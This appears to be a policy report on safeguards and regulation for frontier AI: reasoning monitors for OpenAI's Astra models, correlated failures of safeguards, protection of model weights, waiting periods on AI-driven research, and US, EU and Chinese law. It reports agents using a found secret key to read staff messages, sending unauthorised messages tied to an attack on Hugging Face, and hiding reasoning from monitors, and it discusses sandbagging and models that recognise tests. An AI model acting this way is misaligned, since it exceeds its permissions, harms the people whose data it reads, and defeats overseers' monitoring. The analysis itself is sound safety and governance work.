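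To see how often such misbehaviour might occur, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks in simulation. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would strongly object. In one case Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read staff messages without permission. Astra's rate is only 0.063%, but a service that handled a million similar tasks a day would produce about 630 serious flags. Investigating that many carefully would take a large staff, and the flags don't include anything the monitor missed.

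Written reasoning is particularly useful to a monitor because an agent can have a harmful purpose even when its actions look innocent. If an agent does poor safety research, for example, its actions alone may not show whether it was incapable or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning. It is often shorter and leaves out incriminating information, and Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning.

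Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an arbitrary rule about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about a thousand tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to keep its intentions out of that reasoning.

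There are still reasons for some confidence. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage the company's systems in a simulation, a sensitive monitor that saw both its actions and its reasoning caught nearly every attempt. The live system did less well because it also has to decide which alerts are urgent enough to page the security team. Most of the worrying results come from tests where OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do.

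But models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI said in September that it would accept only limited further loss of monitoring without new evidence of good alignment. Two months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

Competition could make this worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped design, which can let a model do more of its thinking before it writes anything. OpenAI is fairly sure the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Several safety experts were more worried that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Without one, a company that kept its models' reasoning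 readable might fall behind competitors that did not.

### What happens when safeguards fail together

Companies use several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. If three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful actions, and they fail independently, then all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of harmful actions, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that a shared weakness defeats all three safeguards 2% of the time, and that they fail independently otherwise. The share that gets through is:

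**0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098, or about 1 in 48**

Nearly all of that comes from the shared weakness. The table shows that improving the individual safeguards helps little while the weakness remains.

| Safeguards | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|
| Three, fully independent | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three, with a 2% shared weakness | 1 in 48 |
| The same, but each misses only 1% on its own | 1 in 50 |
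| The same as the second row, with the shared weakness cut to 1% | 1 in 91 |
| The same as the second row, plus a fourth 10% safeguard without the weakness | 1 in 477 |

A developer in the second row would therefore gain far more from adding one safeguard of a different kind than from making the existing three ten times better. A limit enforced by separate hardware is a good candidate because it doesn't rely on an AI system's judgement.

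The model can give several safeguards the same weakness. OpenAI found that coding agents often misbehave because they treat an action as allowed unless it is clearly prohibited. If a developer builds the agent, the filter and the monitor from the same model, all three might make this mistake, and the monitor would approve the agent's misbehaviour. A model that recognises tests could cause a similar problem. Its alignment training would look successful and its monitor would look reliable, because the developer had measured both in tests that the model could distinguish from real work.

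OpenAI knows about this risk and, for biology, trains Astra's refusals separately from its filters so that they are less likely to fail on the same requests. But separate training removes only some causes of shared failure, because two systems trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes. Nobody has published a good estimate of how often these safeguards fail together, so the 2% above is only an illustration.

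### Reporting incidents and withdrawing a model

Incident reports let other developers prepare for a failure before it happens to them. AISI based its supply-chain simulation on earlier cases in which models had attacked real software projects, and so found similar behaviour in Astra before its release. The institute warned that this method won't find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown.

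Public registers, such as the one run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, record AI incidents. The OECD's entry on Astra's launch, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), includes an AI-generated summary. A register based on published articles can't include incidents that companies keep to themselves, so it is a poor substitute for reports from developers. Developers can report only what they notice, so reporting depends on monitoring.

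If a model turns out to be dangerous, a developer that hosts it can switch it off for every customer at once. This gets harder as people come to rely on it. A company that had replaced most of its accountants with a human-level system could not quickly rehire them, and a hospital might be safer with a slightly faulty system than with none. A developer would need to keep an older model ready to take over, and customers would need to practise switching to it.

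OpenAI avoided having to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra from users by never releasing it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that its replacement came out nearly two months later, and that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. A two-month delay causes fairly little disruption when customers still have the previous model. Switching off a system after millions of people have built their work around it would be far more disruptive, so a developer would probably wait for stronger evidence of danger before doing so.

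### Protecting the weights

All of this assumes that the developer controls the computers on which the model runs, which stops being true once somebody steals the weights.

AISI often tests models with their safeguards off, so its results suggest what such a thief might get. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the target systems in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

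The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. A setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, no security staff were watching, and one of Windows' standard protections was off. But at $168 a run, the price would not stop many attackers. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI says the public version has stricter safeguards and that wider access requires extra vetting. Those protections would no longer apply to a stolen copy.

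OpenAI encrypts Astra's weights, restricts who can access them, isolates its research networks and limits outgoing traffic. Limiting traffic works because the file is so large. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and a company lets no more than 20 gigabytes a day leave the network that holds them. A thief would need at least 100 days to copy them out, which gives the company time to notice. Encryption protects the file in storage, but the computers running the model must be able to decrypt it. Encryption therefore can't remove the threat from an employee with the right permissions, or from an AI agent that gains them.

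### When a developer publishes the weights

Some developers publish their weights deliberately, which is known as open release. The new operator then decides which safeguards to use.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | What happens when somebody else runs a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and refusal training | Harm on the model's own initiative, and help with harmful requests | It remains at first, but further training can undo it |
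| Filters and inspection of internals | Harmful answers that get past refusals | They are missing unless the new operator installs them |
| Access in stages | Dangerous people getting dangerous abilities | It no longer applies |
| Limits on tools and permissions | An agent reaching systems it doesn't need | The new operator sets them |
| Monitoring | Harm that nobody notices | The developer can't see what the model does |
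| Incident reporting | Repeated failures | The developer learns only what others tell it |
| Withdrawal | Continued use of a dangerous model | The developer can't recall the copy |

A responsible company or university may run an open model with excellent safeguards, but it can't make anyone else do so.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones. If that held for hacking, people could download a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra around January 2027. The estimate may be wrong for any particular ability, because a model can catch up on general tests while remaining a weaker hacker. People would also need expensive hardware to run a model comparable to Astra. But a government that plans to rely on the safeguards of a few closed models should expect only months of protection from them.

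The lag is also counted from a model's release, by which time the developer may have been using it internally for months. A model used internally for three months before release would be about seven months old when an open equivalent appeared. If the developer shared its findings with defenders during those three months, they would have nearly twice as long to prepare.

There are good arguments for open release. Researchers outside the company can study the model's activations and try new kinds of alignment training, which they can't do through an ordinary customer account. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Countries without a frontier developer don't have to worry that a foreign company or government will cut them off. Open models also give customers an alternative to a few large companies, which matters more if AI does much of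 a country's work. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about markets with few models applies here too.

These benefits are large for models that can't do much damage, and most open models so far have probably been worth releasing. The benefits are harder to weigh against the risk once a model can break into well-defended networks, because nobody can reverse the release if it goes badly. A release adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable model, but the first open model at a new level of capability gives attackers something they did not have.

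A developer could delay publishing a model's weights until defenders have used the closed version to find and fix flaws. Before publishing, the developer should test the model with its refusals trained away and no filters in place, since some users will run it that way.

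## How could the use of AI to build more capable AI be limited?

A rule that takes effect when a model goes on sale does little to limit AI-driven AI research, because that research happens inside the company. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but according to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company hopes to train the same base model further and make later GPT-6 models from it.

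A limit on this research therefore has to cover what the company does in private. It could govern who makes the decisions, how soon staff may use a new model, how capable a model they may train, or how much computing power they may use.

### Human approval of research decisions

One option is to require a person's approval. Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, automatic checks, such as a program's tests, judge the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system makes, checks and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all the research they surveyed has a human on the loop.

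Reviewing every change would soon become impractical. If a company's agents propose 1,000 changes a day and a person needs half an hour to understand each one, the company needs about 63 full-time reviewers. With ten times as many agents, it would need about 625. It would have to slow its agents down or let people approve changes they hadn't understood.

It makes more sense to require human approval only for a few important decisions. The survey suggests including any change to the tests or scores that define "better". If an AI system speeds up training code and is judged against a fixed test, people can check its work. If it can also rewrite the test, its scores may keep rising while the models get worse in ways the test no longer measures. Chen and colleagues think the safety stakes are concentrated in closed loops like this. People could also decide whether to start each large training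 run, since these runs are rare and expensive.

Approval is a weak speed limit, though. A manager can approve a training run in an afternoon.

### Amodei's five principles

In September 2026 Dario Amodei mentioned a possible "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement as a subject for global talks, according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. On 30 November Amodei proposed putting one into law, as one of five principles for legislation. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, explains:

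1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess a frontier model's risks when it starts training the model and when staff start using it, as well as at release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or a licensed outside body would test the models. If the risk was unacceptable, the authorities could block training and internal use as well as release.
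3. **Embedded evaluators.** They would check the company's safety practices from inside, much as bank supervisors do.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the abilities of future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.
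5. **Pacing by capability.** The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set level of ability without safety and security to match.

Safety work would be exempt, as it is in Anthropic's own 14-day trial. That trial is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the trial over time. Amodei describes such voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

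Zvi Mowshowitz supports the first three principles but doubts they would have much effect. The leading companies already test their models, and he thinks a company could game a risk report if it wanted to. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and keeps another that it treats as the real one.

The power to block a model would give the tests more force, provided the tests can show whether the model is dangerous. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think nobody can reliably tell. According to Common Dreams, they fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a good objection to any rule that relies on judging models one at a time. It matters less for the waiting period, which applies to every significantly better model even if the tests find nothing wrong.

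### What a waiting period does

Amodei compares the wait before a model helps build the next one to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait is meant to slow the cycle and give people time to study the model.

If a company can't begin a new generation of AI until the wait for the last one ends, the number of generations a year is 365 divided by the sum of the days a generation takes and the days of waiting.

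| Waiting period | If a generation takes three months | If it takes one month | If it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 a year | 12 | No limit |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 8.2 | 26 |
| 60 days | 2.4 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

If each generation of AI takes three months to develop, a 90-day wait between generations halves the pace, while a 14-day wait barely changes it. A fixed wait slows progress proportionally more as research gets faster. If each generation takes one month, a 90-day wait cuts the number per year from twelve to three. Even if research took no time, the 90-day wait would limit progress to about four generations a year.

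The table overstates the slowdown, because staff would keep working with the previous model during the wait. If research goes 1.5 times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a 90-day wait would produce as much research as 60 days with the new model, so the company would lose 30 days rather than 90. It would then manage about three generations a year instead of two. A 14-day wait would set it back less than five days and allow 3.8 generations a year.

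In general, if research goes g times as fast with the new model as with the old one, then:

**days lost = length of wait × (1 − 1/g)**

A 90-day wait before using a new model for AI research sets the research back by about 8 days if the model would speed it up by 10%, and by 60 days if it would triple the speed. The rule therefore delays research most when a new model is a big jump, which is when people most need time to study it.

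For now, limiting this use of AI would slow a company only slightly. Lifland and colleagues estimate that Anthropic progresses about 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would without it. On that estimate, a company that stopped using AI altogether for 90 days would lose only about 37 days of progress, and it would lose less if it went back to the previous model instead.

Companies also work on several models at once. Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Under a 90-day wait, staff could have started using the first for capability research around October, while the other two were still waiting. They would always have had a model to work with, but it would have been about three months old. The company could still finish more than four models a year. However, the rule is meant to slow the chain in which each model helps to build the next, and that chain could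 grow by at most about four models a year.

The wait also has to be long enough for people to learn something. METR's study of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not into 14. OpenAI took about ten weeks after its agents' first unauthorised message to connect the agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Two weeks is enough to run standard tests, but probably not to investigate a strange result.

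### Are the waits too short or too long?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then add only 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

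On the same assumption, the proposed legal wait would add 360 to 540 days. But Häggström generously assumes no progress happens during a wait. If staff using the older model kept two-thirds of their pace, the 84 days would shrink to 28 and the 540 to 180.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety organisation, also thinks the waits are too short. Common Dreams reports that he told TechCrunch nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The waiting period allows this because it limits the number of generations but not how much each one improves. A company held to three generations a year would have a reason to make each improvement larger. Only the principle of pacing by capability addresses the size of the improvements.

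Another critic, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker. This concern is serious because the agency could extend the wait. An extension with no upper limit is a ban in practice, and officials could impose it without the debate that a ban would get. A law could limit each extension and require the agency to publish its reasons, which would still leave time to examine an alarming model.

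For people who think any delay is harmful, the main drawbacks of a limit are that AI's benefits arrive later and the American lead over China shrinks. In the example above, a company that produces three generations a year instead of four falls three months behind its unrestricted pace every year. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A Chinese developer that kept up the full pace could close that gap in two to four years, if nothing else changed. Losing the lead would be a real drawback, but the United States would have some time to seek a matching limit from China.

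Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with much of Amodei's essay, doubts that Anthropic will work for it. According to Common Dreams, he complained that the only federal bill the company has promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

### Ways around a waiting period

The exemption for safety work is hard to define, because much of that work also makes models more capable. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is strengthening its reinforcement learning tasks to improve alignment. If a practice task has a loophole, the model can learn to cheat. Closing the loophole should make the model more honest, but also better at the task, since it can get a reward only by doing the work. A team that wanted to use a new model early could therefore truthfully describe a lot of its work as safety research.

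A regulator could restrict work according to where it ends up rather than its purpose. The developer could not put anything its staff made with the waiting model into a more capable one until the wait was over. This would close most of the gap, but would also delay safety improvements to the next model.

A company could also avoid Amodei's wait by training a series of small improvements, because the wait applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". If a 10% gain counts as significant, a company could train three models in a row, each 9% better than the last, and end up 30% ahead without waiting. The regulator can prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, so that the second 9% gain would trigger the rule. Somebody would still have to measure the gains quickly, because new models can follow one another closely. Freedom Bunker counts four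 Gemini 4 frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

Some improvements don't involve a new model. An AI agent consists of a model and a "harness", which is the instructions, tools and memory around it, and Chen and colleagues note that an agent can edit its own harness. Nearly a third of the papers they surveyed are about systems that improve while in use, often with their weights unchanged. A model that had completed its wait could become a much better researcher this way without falling under a rule about newly trained models.

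The restriction should apply from the start of training until a fixed time after training ends. Developers save working copies of a model during training, and if the restriction started later, staff could use one of these copies for research before it took effect.

Outsiders cannot yet verify that a company is keeping the automation of its AI research below a given limit. Chen and colleagues describe measurement good enough for governance as the field's "most underpopulated niche". A waiting period is easier to check, because an embedded evaluator could look up which model ran which jobs without estimating how much AI had sped up the research. The evaluator would still have to decide which jobs were safety work, and would need to see commercially sensitive research to do so. Mowshowitz says companies promised evaluators employee-like access but have so far given them less, partly to protect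 such secrets.

### Blocking training at a capability threshold

The authorities can apply a waiting period only after a model exists. Amodei's fifth principle would let them stop training itself, and OpenAI has proposed something similar. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted article, summarises a post in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI call for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would move as human abilities grow and people become more confident in the safeguards. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further.

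OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Developers can often predict a large training run's perplexity from smaller runs, which would let a regulator apply a threshold before the large run starts.

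But perplexity is a poor guide to what happens later in training, because reinforcement learning can make a model far better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. Companies would also have to use the same test texts and allow for the different ways their models divide text into pieces.

OpenAI wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model, but it doesn't specify the threshold or how a developer would pass. If each model had to be at least as easy to monitor as the one before, for example, GPT-6 Astra would probably have failed, because OpenAI itself found its reasoning harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

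### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI has a more detailed proposal for reinforcement learning. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run at that stage. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". The requirement can apply partway through a run because the model already works by then, so the developer can test it and stop training.

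The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the documentation should cover:

- **Alignment.** Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to hack the tests, and stop a run if the model recognises tests too often. The programs that mark its work should not see its reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to write reasoning that merely looks good.
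- **Containment.** Developers should use copies of the model from partway through training to attack the sandbox, and fix the weaknesses this reveals.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should alert a person and pause the run before harm occurs. Developers should store the agents' records where nobody can alter them.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may take part, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. So OpenAI still decides whether its own argument is good enough. Mowshowitz isn't sure the September guidelines would be sufficient, but thinks carrying them out fully would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice.

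These safety cases address harm during training. They don't limit how much the finished model speeds up work on the next one, because even a perfectly contained training run can produce a model that is excellent at AI research. To slow this cycle, the review before internal deployment would also have to cover the model's effect on research. The company might have to estimate how much faster its research would go with the new model and show that its testing and monitoring could keep up.

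### Caps on computing power

In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes controlling AI hardware. Software is easy to copy and move across borders, but AI chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make, and officials can count them. He compares the chips to enriched uranium, but says they have the advantage that manufacturers can build controls into them.

He describes four such controls. A chip could report its location and shut down if it was in the wrong place. It could connect only to approved chips, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could run a model no faster than a set speed. It could also stop after a licensed amount of computation until a regulator renewed the licence, so the regulator could switch the model off by withholding renewal.

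A cap on the size of a single training run would do little to slow the research loop, because a company could still run any number of smaller experiments and copies of an AI researcher. A cap on the company's total computing power would limit both. In Greenblatt's equation for software progress, halving the computing power for experiments slows progress by about 27%, which is close to the effect of the 90-day wait in the example where staff kept using the older model.

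Holding computing power constant would not stop progress from speeding up. If AI multiplied research labour by ten, the equation implies that progress would be about 3.5 times as fast, even with no new chips for experiments. To keep the original pace, the regulator would have to cut the computing power available for experiments to about 6% of its former level. These figures are only as reliable as the equation, but they suggest that a cap would have to get much tighter as AI researchers and algorithms improved.

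A cap is still easier to verify than most of the alternatives, because outsiders can measure computation without understanding the research. But these measurements don't show what the computation is for, so a strict cap would slow safety research along with everything else unless the regulator licensed extra computing power for it. Somebody would then again have to decide which projects counted as safety research.

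## Which guard rails does the law already require?

No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a developer to get approval before it releases a frontier model or lets its own staff use one. China comes closest. Companies there must register many public AI services before launch, but not services they use only internally. Elsewhere, laws on frontier models mostly require companies to publish how they manage risk, follow their own policies and report serious incidents.

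| Measure | Who it covers | Due before release | Does internal use count? | Who checks | Can an authority block a model? | Maximum penalty | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers on the EU market, with extra duties normally from 10²⁵ operations | Documentation, plus testing and risk reduction for the largest models | Mostly not | European Commission | Yes, it can restrict or withdraw one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines 2 August 2026 |
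| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework and transparency report | Yes, in confidential summaries | State offices receive reports | No | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much as in California | Much as in California | A new state office | No | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
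| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Much as in California | Yes | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | No | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute | Nothing | No | AI Security Institute, if the company agrees | No | None | – |
| China, generative AI measures | Public services that could sway opinion | Security assessment and registration | No | Cyberspace Administration | Yes | Suspension, and fines under other laws | August 2023 |
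| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls and outside assessment, with no deadline | Yes, in principle | An auditor each company chooses | No | None | 29 September 2026 |

The technical standard for China's approval process lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with content that threatens the state. Most of them concern what a chatbot tells the public. The process was not designed for the dangers discussed here, and a company could pass with a model that is excellent at hacking.

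The European Commission has the strongest powers over dangerous abilities. A provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will reach 10²⁵ operations, then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can evaluate the model itself and have it taken off the market. But the act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, so a company that used a model only for its own research could avoid most of these duties. The Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months, which is too short to judge how it will use that power.

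### How California's law works

California's SB 53 was the first law of its kind in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text. Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue starts a training run that will use more than 10²⁶ operations.

1. **Safety framework.** The company must publish a framework on ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. It must also follow the framework and review it every year.
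2. **Internal use.** Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential.
3. **Release.** The company publishes a transparency report with its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played. It may do so at the same moment as it releases the model, so nobody outside has to see the report first.
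4. **Incidents.** The company has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
5. **Penalty.** If the company breaks one of these duties or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Nobody else can sue for this penalty.

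The statute specifies which topics the framework must cover but not what the company must promise. A company can set its capability thresholds very high and still comply. It can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law makes a voluntary promise enforceable while it lasts. This is a real improvement on the safety frameworks of a few years ago, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

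The law also defines incidents narrowly. A "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Theft of the weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack on Hugging Face caused neither. It might have counted under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could have disputed. Even if the clause applied, OpenAI would have had until about 4 August to report the attack, two weeks after publicly admitting it.

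Federal agencies have since written a definition that fits the July attack much better. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the definition covers significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take and that compromise the operator's controls, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The agencies also define near misses. Following their document is voluntary, but a legislature could copy the definition into law.

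California's $1 million penalty is about ten minutes' revenue for the imagined company. The EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue. So California's penalty alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major release, though a company might care more about the publicity of a lawsuit.

The protection for employees may matter more than the fine, because the state doesn't inspect models and so depends heavily on employees' warnings. If employees who work on the risk of critical incidents warn the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger, the company may not punish them for it. If an employee shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Employees who don't work on these risks don't get this protection, although California's general whistleblower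 law still applies.

### What the other state laws add

Illinois will be the only one of the three states to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes them as compliance audits, so a company could pass by following its own framework even if that framework is too weak.

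Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. State authorities also receive the redacted copy. The company must keep the full copy for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward, so investigators could presumably demand it after an accident.

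New York's RAISE Act is mostly modeled on California's law, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Its maximum penalties are the same as Illinois's, and higher than California's for repeated violations.

Two other California bills deal with the people who check AI. In its 2025 version, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and meet independence standards. SB 813, as introduced that year, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify models, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over harm. Certification would have been optional, and neither version required approval before release.

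California came closer to banning dangerous releases in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have forbidden a company to release a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The governor vetoed it, and the state later enacted a milder law, SB 53.

### Voluntary checks in Washington

The federal government has so far asked companies to cooperate. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

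The White House finished the framework in August, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and focused it on models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). CBS News found that the White House still had not published the document more than a month later (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what a company had to do to pass, or whether the framework even defined passing.

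The federal testing body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is also weak. Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It hired a director in April and dismissed them within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear will let politics influence the results. Others think closer ties to the president might bring it more money. The center has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

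On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

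The accord covers training, so it applies earlier in development than most of the laws in the table. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single way of testing, so each company can choose an assessor and agree with that assessor on what to measure. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Such a law could set a deadline, require a qualified auditor and impose a penalty.

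### Why regulators can approve medicines and aircraft

People who want mandatory approval often point to medicines and aircraft. In the United States, a company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration before it first tests a new drug on people, then wait 30 days, during which the agency can put the trial on hold. To sell the drug, the company needs substantial evidence, normally from controlled trials, that the drug works for a stated use, and the benefits for that use must outweigh the risks.

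An aircraft maker needs a certificate for each design. The wing must bear one and a half times the greatest load engineers expect in service. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which in practice means a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this through flight alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, by the 3/n rule. Makers instead calculate the chance from the failure rates of parts. If two hydraulic systems fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

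| What approval needs | Medicine | Aircraft | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined use | A stated illness, dose and group of patients | Set limits on weight, speed and weather | Almost any task, often one the developer never considered |
| Agreed tests | Controlled trials with outcomes fixed in advance | Published load, system and flight tests | Tests that differ between companies and go out of date quickly |
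| Failure data | Trial results and reports of side effects | Decades of accident and component records | A few years of incidents, many of them private |

In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to the US Senate in 2023, the computer scientist explained why AI developers lack the kind of evidence aircraft engineers have. According to Russell, developers used to build AI from components they understood and could usually predict whether a change would improve it, but this changed with deep learning, which adjusts billions of numbers at once. His group found that an average player could beat Go programs rated far above the human champion by using an unusual but legal style of play. Years of ordinary games had not revealed this weakness.

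Not knowing how a model works doesn't rule out approving it, though. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked. Drug trials can make up for this gap in knowledge because patients' bodies are fairly similar, the dose is fixed, and being in a trial doesn't change how a pill works. But a frontier model may behave differently when it detects a test, and its users can give it new tools after approval.

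So a regulator can't yet certify that a general-purpose model is safe, but it could assess narrower questions, such as whether a version with its filters on gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, or whether agents can escape from the network where staff will use them. It could also require a 30-day wait before internal deployment, like the one before the first human trial. The developer would submit its evidence, and the regulator could stop staff from using the model if the evidence was poor.

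Approval also depends on a capable regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after letting Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Two of the aircraft then crashed, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down. An AI regulator with a budget of $10 million a year would have to delegate even more.

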